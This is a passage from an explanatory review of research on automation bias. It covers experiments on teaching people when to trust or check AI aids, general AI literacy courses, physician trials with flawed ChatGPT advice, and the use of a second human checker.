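| The 100 foreign claims | 40 | 500 | 1,350 | 1,850 |

A user who knows only the average accuracy does best by checking nothing, because a five-minute check saves about two and a half minutes on average. A user who knows about the foreign claims can save 12 minutes with each five-minute check, and catches almost five times as many errors for the same effort as someone who checks claims at random.

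The benefit depends on the user recognising the weak cases. If the user identifies only half of the foreign claims and mistakes 50 ordinary claims for foreign ones, the 100 checks catch 22.5 errors on average, and the saving compared with checking nothing falls from 700 minutes to 175. Even a user who recognises every foreign claim misses 45 errors among the ordinary ones, more than half of the total. Leaving the ordinary claims unchecked is acceptable here, but if an uncaught error took more than 100 minutes to fix, the user would need to check them too.

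### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues tested how people respond to an explanation of an aid's errors. University students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They initially considered their automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve that trust.

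Explaining why an aid makes an error can make the error seem excusable. If people know that an aid looks for human shapes, they may see a false alarm over a bush as an understandable mistake and not as a sign that the aid is bad. But they can't tell from the reason for an error how often the aid makes it. The explanation can therefore prevent distrust whether or not that distrust is justified.

A trainer who stages a failure of an automated aid and then explains it may restore some of the trust that the failure removed. The trainer should therefore also tell trainees the aid's error rate.

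Understanding how a tool works may also have backfired in an experiment with a writing assistant. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of such tools to write a job application letter in about 20 minutes. The assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text at a time, and the researchers had it add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generated the suggestions, how the software filtered them, and how the existing text influenced them.

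People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system gave them too much confidence in it. Hearing about the filter may also have reassured them, although it removed duplicates and blocked content but did not correct grammar.

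The result should be replicated before anyone drops such explanations from a course. A pilot with eight people found the opposite pattern. Flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who had learned the mechanism and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main experiment, 42% of those who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of those who watched the shorter one. That difference could be due to chance, but it might still explain some of the extra errors.

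Rismani and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate it. Understanding the mechanism may be more useful with cruise control because drivers can connect it to particular situations on the road. A writer who knows that a language model predicts likely continuations can't work out from that which of five sentences contains the wrong verb.

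### Telling users which errors to expect

Two aids with the same overall accuracy can call for different checks. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied this with 70 young adults who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. An aid drew a box around anything it took for a mine. It was right about 83 of every 100 images throughout, but the experimenters changed the balance between false alarms and missed mines:

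| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines in 50 images with one | 11 | 5 |
| Images with a box that contained a mine | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Images without a box that contained no mine | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

A user has more reason to search the images the aid left unmarked when it gives fewer false alarms, because a fifth of those images then contain a mine. When it gives more false alarms, the user needs to check its boxes more carefully. A user told only that the aid is 83% accurate overall would not know which of these applies.

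Each person worked through 100 images with each setting and received no feedback on their answers. Before each set, the experimenters told half of the participants whether to expect a high or low rate of false alarms and gave a percentage. They told the others only that the aid was imperfect and that its makers could adjust the number of false alarms. Everyone saw an example of each kind of error.

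Participants who knew the setting trusted the aid more. They were about equally willing to report a mine under both settings, which made sense because half of the images contained a mine in each. Uninformed participants were more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms, so they seem to have shifted with the aid without knowing that its setting had changed.

However, knowing the setting did not make people better at telling mines from other objects. The aid did not help much either. After some practice, participants were 84% accurate without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. So the information increased trust in an aid that was not improving people's accuracy, much as the explanation did in the experiment with camouflaged soldiers.

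The information may have been confusing. According to the published script, participants heard that 12% or 24% of trials would produce a false alarm, but these percentages applied only to images without a mine, so the real rates were 6% and 12% of all trials. In the script, the aid also finds fewer mines at the higher false-alarm rate, when it actually found more. This may be a mistake in the article rather than in what participants heard. A clearer lesson would give people the last two rows of the table, which show what a box, or no box, means for the image in front of them.

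### Learning from chosen examples

Telling people a tool's error rate may not have a lasting effect. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, describe earlier research in which an AI model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model in use. They propose teaching people through worked examples that show where the model does well and badly.

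Their method starts with a simple model of how people learn. When a new case arrives, the learner recalls similar examples from training and takes the action that most of them support, giving closer matches more weight. If no example is similar enough, the learner follows habit. A computer then searches a set of past cases for the example that would prevent the most errors by this imaginary learner, adds it to the lesson plan, and repeats the search. It also calculates how widely each lesson should apply.

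Mozannar and colleagues proved that, for a learner who fits this description and never applies a lesson too widely, the chosen examples achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. In a simulation of image recognition, four examples raised such a learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

Real people learned much less. The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia, with a button that let an AI model answer for them. The model was a simulation that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers went through nine lessons, each with four steps:

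1. They answered a question or let the model answer.
2. They saw the correct answer and the model's answer.
3. They saw two contrasting questions and a list of words typical of the topic.
4. They wrote a rule about when to rely on the model, such as that it was good at questions about musicians.

The trained workers then answered 15 new questions, on eight of which the model was wrong. Their answers were scored out of 100 for how closely the words matched the correct answer. They averaged 58.2, compared with 57.6 for 50 workers who had no lessons. The trained workers were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because only the untrained workers could see the model's answer before deciding whether to use it.

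Trained workers scored higher than untrained ones when they answered alone (67.6 against 57.6) but lower when they used the model (50.7 against 57.8). The model was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who chose at random when to use the model would score about 46.7 on those answers. The trained workers' true average on those answers could plausibly lie between 46 and 55, so the lessons may not have helped them choose when to use the model.

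Only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote the right rules. Of the rest, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 overall and the others 53.5, but they may simply have been more attentive. Even these workers often failed to follow their own rules, scoring only 53.4 when they used the model. This was a favourable test, because few real aids are always right on one topic and always wrong on another.

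### Writing the rules for people

Because half of the workers could not work out the rules, the next version of the method supplied them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how people performed alone and when they chose to use an aid. An algorithm then placed similar cases close together and looked for groups in which people's habits led to the most avoidable errors. It scored each group by the gain from following a rule:

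gain = errors when people follow their habit − errors when they follow the rule

If people make 25 errors on 100 night-time pictures by following their habit, but would make 10 by always using the aid, the rule "use the aid on night-time pictures" has a gain of 15 avoided errors. The algorithm keeps a group of pictures only if the gain is large enough, the same advice suits most pictures in the group, and the group is neither too small nor too large.

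A language model then described each group in words. The software looked for cases outside the group that fitted the description and cases inside it that did not, and asked the model to revise the description using these counterexamples. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in any weather, but left out that the highways were empty. After the software found a busy street that resembled the description, the model added that the roads were clear and uncongested.

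For each rule, trainees tried a case and learned whether they and the aid had been right. They then saw the rule, how accurate people and the aid were on such cases, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on blurred road pictures, where people had to say whether there was a traffic light, and on multiple-choice exam questions, where the aid was the language model GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each condition of the traffic-light experiment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

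| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Aid alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with aid, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with aid, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with aid, no lessons, rules shown with matching cases | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons improved traffic-light detection by 5.4 percentage points, and the true gain is plausibly between about 2 and 9 points. They made no measurable difference on the exam questions. In the traffic-light task, participants pressed the button to use the aid's answer more often, with the rate rising from 16.5% to 25.5% of cases. That is encouraging for people who use aids too little, but it doesn't show that such lessons reduce complacency.

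It also does not show that the particular rules mattered. A simpler course, which used groups from an older algorithm and left out the written rules, raised accuracy to 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the courses could easily be due to chance, and practice with feedback may explain much of the benefit of both.

Everyone in these experiments, including people who had no lessons, had also seen a card describing the aid. For traffic lights, the card gave the aid's average accuracy as 78%, with 90% for pictures containing more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 86% for those with none. These figures are accurate but hard to use. Knowing about a weak case is useful only if people can recognise it without the aid and the aid is clearly less accurate on it than on other pictures. Someone who can tell that a blurred picture contains one to four traffic lights already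 knows the answer. People can recognise daytime or overcast pictures for themselves, but the card gave the aid's accuracy on those as 75%, which is close to the average.

### Why the lessons fell short with a language model

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated three possible reasons the lessons had failed on the exam questions: language models might have no weak cases worth teaching, the algorithm might have described those cases badly, or the experiment might have measured the wrong thing.

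To decide whether a kind of case is worth teaching, they used two measures:

coverage = the model's errors on this kind of case ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on this kind of case ÷ right answers on it

In the insurance example, foreign claims have a coverage of 40 ÷ 85, or 47%, and an error ratio of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. A lesson about them would therefore address nearly half of the errors, in cases where errors are common. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer in every three. GPT-3.5's error ratio reached this minimum in several subjects in the exam questions, so there were weak cases to teach.

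The algorithm was less successful at describing the weak cases. On a five-point scale of how well descriptions matched known weak cases, the 2023 method in its basic form scored between 2.4 and 3.1, depending on the model and the questions. A simpler method, which gave another language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. Some of the rules people learned in 2023 were therefore probably poor.

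The choice of measure also affected the results. The 2023 experiment counted correct final answers, but a person who rightly distrusts the model on a law question may still get it wrong because they don't know the law. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen people became better at predicting where the model would fail.

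This result is promising, but the study was a weak test of the lessons. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and no comparison group answered twice without lessons. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught weak cases, so part of the improvement may have come from a general change in how willing participants were to use the model.

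People's accuracy also fell on some subjects, from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. They seem to have matched these questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply, like the insurance user who mistakes ordinary claims for foreign ones. A course should therefore include cases that resemble the ones the tool handles badly but are not among them, and test whether trainees can tell the difference.

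### Explanations beside each answer

Software can also explain each recommendation as it appears. This seems to make training less necessary, because users do not have to remember anything and the explanation concerns the case in front of them. But the explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it may be wrong in the same way.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both very simple explanations and technical or demanding ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into verification looked more promising. The review excluded conference papers, but one of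 these, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, reported similar findings.

A later experiment suggests how explanations can both help and harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI system. Some also saw which features of each item had influenced the advice. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who saw it as more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also tended to consider the system more competent and to place more responsibility on it, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice.

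Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on people's willingness to correct their own mistakes when the advice was right. They varied only the explanations and used questions to measure trust and felt responsibility, so it is uncertain whether these attitudes caused the errors. If they did, a trainer could tell users that an explanation does not make the system responsible for their decision. Earlier experiments on accountability suggest that it may be hard to make people feel this responsibility.

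*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. The experiment varied how detailed the advice was and whether it came with an explanation in ordinary language. These differences affected how often people followed the model, but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its errors.

The 2023 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues compares teaching with display more directly, because some people learned the rules beforehand and others saw them on screen whenever they applied. On the exam questions, people who saw the rules on screen scored almost five percentage points lower and took about nine seconds longer per question. On traffic lights, they scored about one point lower. Both differences in scores could be due to chance, but there is no sign that displaying the rules works better than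 teaching them. People given both the lessons and the display scored 79.9% on traffic lights, no better than people given only the lessons.

A display could still suit rare weak cases that people would forget between training and use, provided it appeared only when needed.

### When the tool is a language model

Lessons about where an aid fails suit an aid that does one job and stays the same for years, but language models answer many kinds of questions and their suppliers replace them often. Mozannar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people have to update their understanding of an aid whenever it changes. They avoided this problem in their experiment by keeping the aid fixed.

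Stringham and colleagues show how quickly such lessons can go out of date. In a set of school mathematics problems, they found five problem types where GPT-3.5's weaknesses met their standard for teaching, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned the older model's weaknesses and then switched to GPT-4o would have at least four outdated rules, and might reject good answers because of them. Both models are now far behind the best available, so neither list describes current tools.

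The comparison also suggests that trainers may have less to teach about where better models fail. Almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors fell outside its one weak case, so a person who had learned that case perfectly would still have met them. Those errors might form smaller patterns, but people would have to remember more rules to catch as many errors, and each rule would apply less often.

Weak cases are also harder to recognise in a conversation with a chatbot than in the experiments. The experiments used questions with labelled subjects and known answers, but people at work ask for whatever they need, often several things at once. A language model can also answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, so one good answer about a contract is weak evidence that the next will be good, even if the two questions look alike to the user.

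Organisations that use a language model for a narrow, repeated job can still teach staff where it fails if they keep the lessons current. To do this, they need a set of their own past cases with expert-confirmed answers, on which they can test each new version of the model before staff use it. For example, if the model extracts payment dates from contracts, the test might show that it handles most contracts well but confuses the signing date with the payment date in those with several amendments. Staff can recognise these contracts without the model's help, and they know which date to check. If the next version no longer makes this mistake, the trainer should withdraw the lesson so that staff do not keep checking for it.

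## General AI literacy courses

AI literacy courses teach how AI systems generally work, what they get wrong and how to check them. They are meant to stay useful when a model changes, whereas a lesson about one model's weak cases has to be rewritten. A school or company can give everyone the same course, whichever tools they use. But the course doesn't cover which particular answers to doubt, so it helps only if people use what they learned to check the answers they get.

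### Short lessons

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short course on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of them spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips for using it wisely. The other 17 read only its opening, which described what ChatGPT is good at.

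The students then worked on eight maths puzzles written for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a solution from ChatGPT, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Students could accept the solution, or reject it and choose from four other answers.

| | Read the lesson | Read only the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

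The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the lesson's effect could plausibly range from 27 percentage points less over-reliance to 13 points more. The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant, although its true size could be from 2 to 33 points.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. But over-reliance may have fallen without the study detecting it, because there were only 36 students. On average, students who read the lesson rejected more of the wrong advice as well as more of the correct advice. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well students told wrong advice from correct advice, is 0.37 for those who read the lesson and 0.73 for the others, so there is no sign that the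 lesson improved this ability.

Many students also could not solve the puzzles themselves, so they had little to check ChatGPT's answers against. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but chose the correct answer in only 22 of those cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A lesson about AI can make students suspicious of a solution without teaching them the maths they need to find the mistake.

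The design may have exaggerated under-reliance. Students who wanted to work out a puzzle for themselves might have pressed "no" before deciding whether ChatGPT was right, which counted as a rejection. Students who had just read about ChatGPT's mistakes had more reason to do this. But both groups took about a minute and a half on average to make their first decision, so the lesson does not seem to have made students think harder at that stage.

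Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin told people that an AI model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, which is closer to training in how a tool works than to a general course. The Estonian trial is too small to overturn these results.

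A short course may also make people use AI more fluently without making them more critical. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on a business case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with people at the company included details that changed the answer.

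| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Rating for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Consultants who took the course gave fewer correct recommendations than those who only had GPT-4. The plausible difference ranges from 22 percentage points fewer to about one point more, so the course may have done no harm but is unlikely to have helped much. These consultants also finished sooner, and their answers were if anything more coherent, so a manager reading a wrong recommendation would have had little reason to doubt it.

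On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, the same course raised the average quality of the work slightly, from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10, so it seems to have succeeded in teaching people to get more out of the model. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which would probably handle the brand case better. But a good prompt does not show the user whether the answer is right, so a course that teaches only prompting leaves this gap with any model.

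### Practice in judging answers

A longer course gives people time to practise judging AI output. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop with 13- to 15-year-olds at a French school. Students first learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong, and discussed common problems in AI answers as a class. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary.

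Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer. The students did not know this. The experiment compared 76 students from the workshop with 40 who had not taken it:

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
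| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students who took the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot had answered correctly. They were not significantly more likely to reject a good prompt, and rejecting one did not lower their scores. Students without the workshop scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, presumably because their replacements left out something the chatbot needed.

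The clearest change was in what students did after a poor answer. Clerc and colleagues found no significant improvement in d′, which they calculated from how often each student accepted good and poor prompts. They suggest that the workshop helped students more with acting on problems than with noticing them. That would be useful, because some people in other experiments sensed that an aid was unreliable and followed it anyway.

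The workshop's benefit is less certain than it appears from these figures. Which classes took the workshop depended on the school timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability beforehand. Another 27 students took the workshop but missed the test, and nobody in the other group could drop out in this way. The analysis also treated students as independent, although students in the same class share teachers and influence each other.

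The test also measured only whether students noticed that a question was incomplete or that an answer did not meet their needs. A student can judge whether an answer addresses the question without knowing whether it is true. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether students would check a confident false statement against another source, which is usually necessary to avoid a commission error.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a larger trial that tests more of these skills. It involved 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. All of them took the same lessons on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions. A computer randomly assigned each class to one of four conditions: a chatbot, a structured procedure for making decisions, both, or neither.

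The procedure, called TRACE, has five steps. Students identify the decision, review the evidence and what is uncertain, compare the alternatives, state their criteria, and then decide, revising the decision if new information arrives. The lessons at first prompted students through every step, then gradually reduced the help to a short cue. The aim was for students to follow the procedure without a reminder, since most workplaces will not provide one.

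The students were first assessed with this support still available. Five days later, they did a new task without the chatbot or the prompts. The students who had used a chatbot also judged ten pieces of fixed AI advice. Some advice was correct, some contained a factual error, and some ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or rested on too little information. To get credit, a student had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a suitable final judgement and explain it adequately. This made it harder to score well just by being suspicious. The trial also recorded how often advice led students to correct a wrong judgement or abandon a right one.

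The registry entry gives this design but no results. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, almost four months after data collection ended. According to the entry, there was an internal analysis plan, and Xiong fixed the marking key in February, before the trial. But outsiders can't confirm from a late registration that Xiong chose the main outcomes before anyone saw the data. Dropout was also uneven. Each group had 120 students, and 114 of those with the chatbot and TRACE completed the advice test, compared with 103 of those with only the chatbot. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the chatbot-only group will look better than it should, and the trial will understate what TRACE added.

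Assigning whole classes also reduces how much a trial can show. With 20 students per class, the standard correction is

effective number of students = actual number ÷ (1 + 19 × share of variation that lies between classes)

If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from differences between classes, the 120 students in a group provide about as much information as 41 students assigned individually. Even this large trial could therefore miss a modest benefit.

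### Errors that remain after training

In medicine, several trials have tested doctors who had already taken a course. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. According to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the course had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

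The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and their ordinary reference sources if they wished. For 22 randomly chosen physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The recommendations for the other 22 had no errors. Three reviewers scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in.

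| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the two groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases without errors, an average loss of 14 points over six cases means a loss of about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Because the others had not read its advice, the loss among those who did may have been larger still.

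The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training remain susceptible to wrong advice. It is easy to read this as evidence that the training failed, but the trial cannot show that, because every participant had taken the course. The effect of training is a difference between two losses:

training effect = untrained people's loss from wrong advice − trained people's loss from wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, made no difference if they would have lost 14, and increased the loss if they would have lost 8. Even a course that reduces automation bias can leave a dangerous amount of it.

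Measuring the effect of training also requires a large untrained group. If the researchers had added 44 untrained physicians and divided them in the same way, the uncertainty in the two losses would have combined, giving the difference between them a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the course had reduced the loss from 20 points to 14, this trial of 88 physicians would probably not have detected the reduction.

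A related trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* introduces the trial by saying it is unknown whether training improves diagnosis when physicians have a language model, but all 60 physicians in the trial were trained. According to the trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, it compared trained doctors who had ChatGPT with trained doctors who did not. The trial therefore tests whether ChatGPT helps trained doctors, but not whether the training helps. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot for second-year medical students, a lecture on what AI can and cannot do came before an exercise with a chatbot, so any errors in the exercise would also be ones that remained after teaching.

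Trained physicians can benefit from further help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on the judgement of three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

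The traffic light showed physicians which particular cases needed checking, something no general course could do. It resembles a display of a tool's weak cases, but it can also flag a kind of error nobody has seen before. However, if the other models make the same mistake, a green light may make wrong advice more convincing. The score combined cases with correct and wrong advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors.

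### West Point cadets and the public

Armed forces are particularly interested in this kind of education. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI which says that training should help reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets study AI and how to make decisions with it.

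Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see all the features they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%).

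The first pair of figures understates how common wrong switches were, because the AI system's advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. They estimated that cadets followed that advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The second pair is harder to interpret because the analysis seems to cover every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the public should have had about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 such rounds and the cadets about 524. These totals are close to the 1,592 and 516 rounds in the analysis. If rounds with matching advice are included, someone who was right, received the same answer from the AI system and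 kept their own would count as having rejected correct advice.

This would explain why the rates are so high. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so a rate of 45% across all rounds would mean that people rejected correct advice about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. Cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's, which would inflate the cadets' rate more. Cadets may therefore have been more willing than the public to accept a correction, and the comparison doesn't show whether their caution about wrong advice also led them to reject correct advice.

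The lower rate of wrong switches is better supported, but it may have little to do with AI education. West Point selects its students, and cadets have reason to take aircraft identification seriously. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, who did little better than chance. People who can identify aircraft themselves have less need of advice. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became widespread in between.

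After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI, and an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, cadets still followed wrong advice less often. But the index had no measurable relationship with following wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Military training in making decisions, or motivation, could also explain the result.

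Another finding suggests that cadets used advice selectively. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often after advice from a tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7% against 11.4%). Teaching people to ask how well a system has been tested may therefore be useful, although the comparison can't show that cadets learned this from a course.

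### What may make a course work

The courses differed in much more than their length:

| | Length | Practice in judging AI output | Tested for rejecting good output or prompts | Comparison with untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | About 4 minutes | No | Yes | Random |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Short videos and documents | No | No | Random |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Yes, with results visible at once | Yes | By school timetable |
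| Xiong | Four sessions of 45 minutes | Yes, with gradually less help | Yes | Random, by class |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20 hours | Yes | No | None |

The French workshop was the only course here with clear signs of better checking, and the only one that gave students practice in judging AI output. The other two courses showed no clear benefit. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. But the workshop also differed from the other courses in its length, its participants and its test. None of these trials compared a lecture with practice of the same length, which would be the most direct test of whether practice matters.

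The workshop also had the advantage of a test that closely matched its teaching. Students practised improving prompts and questioning answers, and the test measured whether they did so on different subjects. The consultants' course taught prompting and improved work that depended on prompting. Each course seems to have helped with roughly what it taught. Similarly, practice with one kind of failure in AutoCAMS did not prepare people for another. An employer who wants staff to catch false statements should probably have them practise finding them in material like their own.

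The staff also need to know enough to recognise the errors. Students in the Estonian trial usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never saw the correct answers did not learn from a chatbot's mistakes. A general course for a mixed audience can hardly cover what accountants, nurses and engineers each need to know to check an answer. It could teach the common principles to everyone and leave the practice to each department, where an expert can supply the correct answers.

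How a course describes AI may also matter. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions believed more strongly that the models could remember things or have intentions than people who watched a video presenting them as tools or machines, or who watched no video. The effects on reliance were less straightforward, so a better description of AI does not replace practice.

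The Estonian lesson would look worse with a more reliable aid. If the aid were wrong once in 100 recommendations, and students' rates of accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones stayed the same, then in every 1,000 recommendations the lesson would prevent less than one accepted error and lead students to reject about 175 additional correct recommendations.

Asking participants whether a course helped is a poor way to find out. The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they made no better use of its advice. In the French study, neither students' opinions of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. An employer would learn more by waiting some weeks after the course and then asking staff to judge a few correct and incorrect answers, without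 telling them which to doubt.

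## Adding a second person

All the training described so far prepares one person to check an aid. Employers can also give the job to two people, as airlines do when they put two pilots in a cockpit. The case for this starts with simple arithmetic. In Skitka's experiment on briefings, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If each of two people misses an event with probability 0.31, and one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both miss it with probability

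0.31 × 0.31 = 0.096

A second person would then cut missed events from 31% to about 10%. The same experiment tested whether this happens, and it did not.

### Students and pilots in pairs

When students worked in pairs, the experimenters randomly chose one as the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for noticing events.

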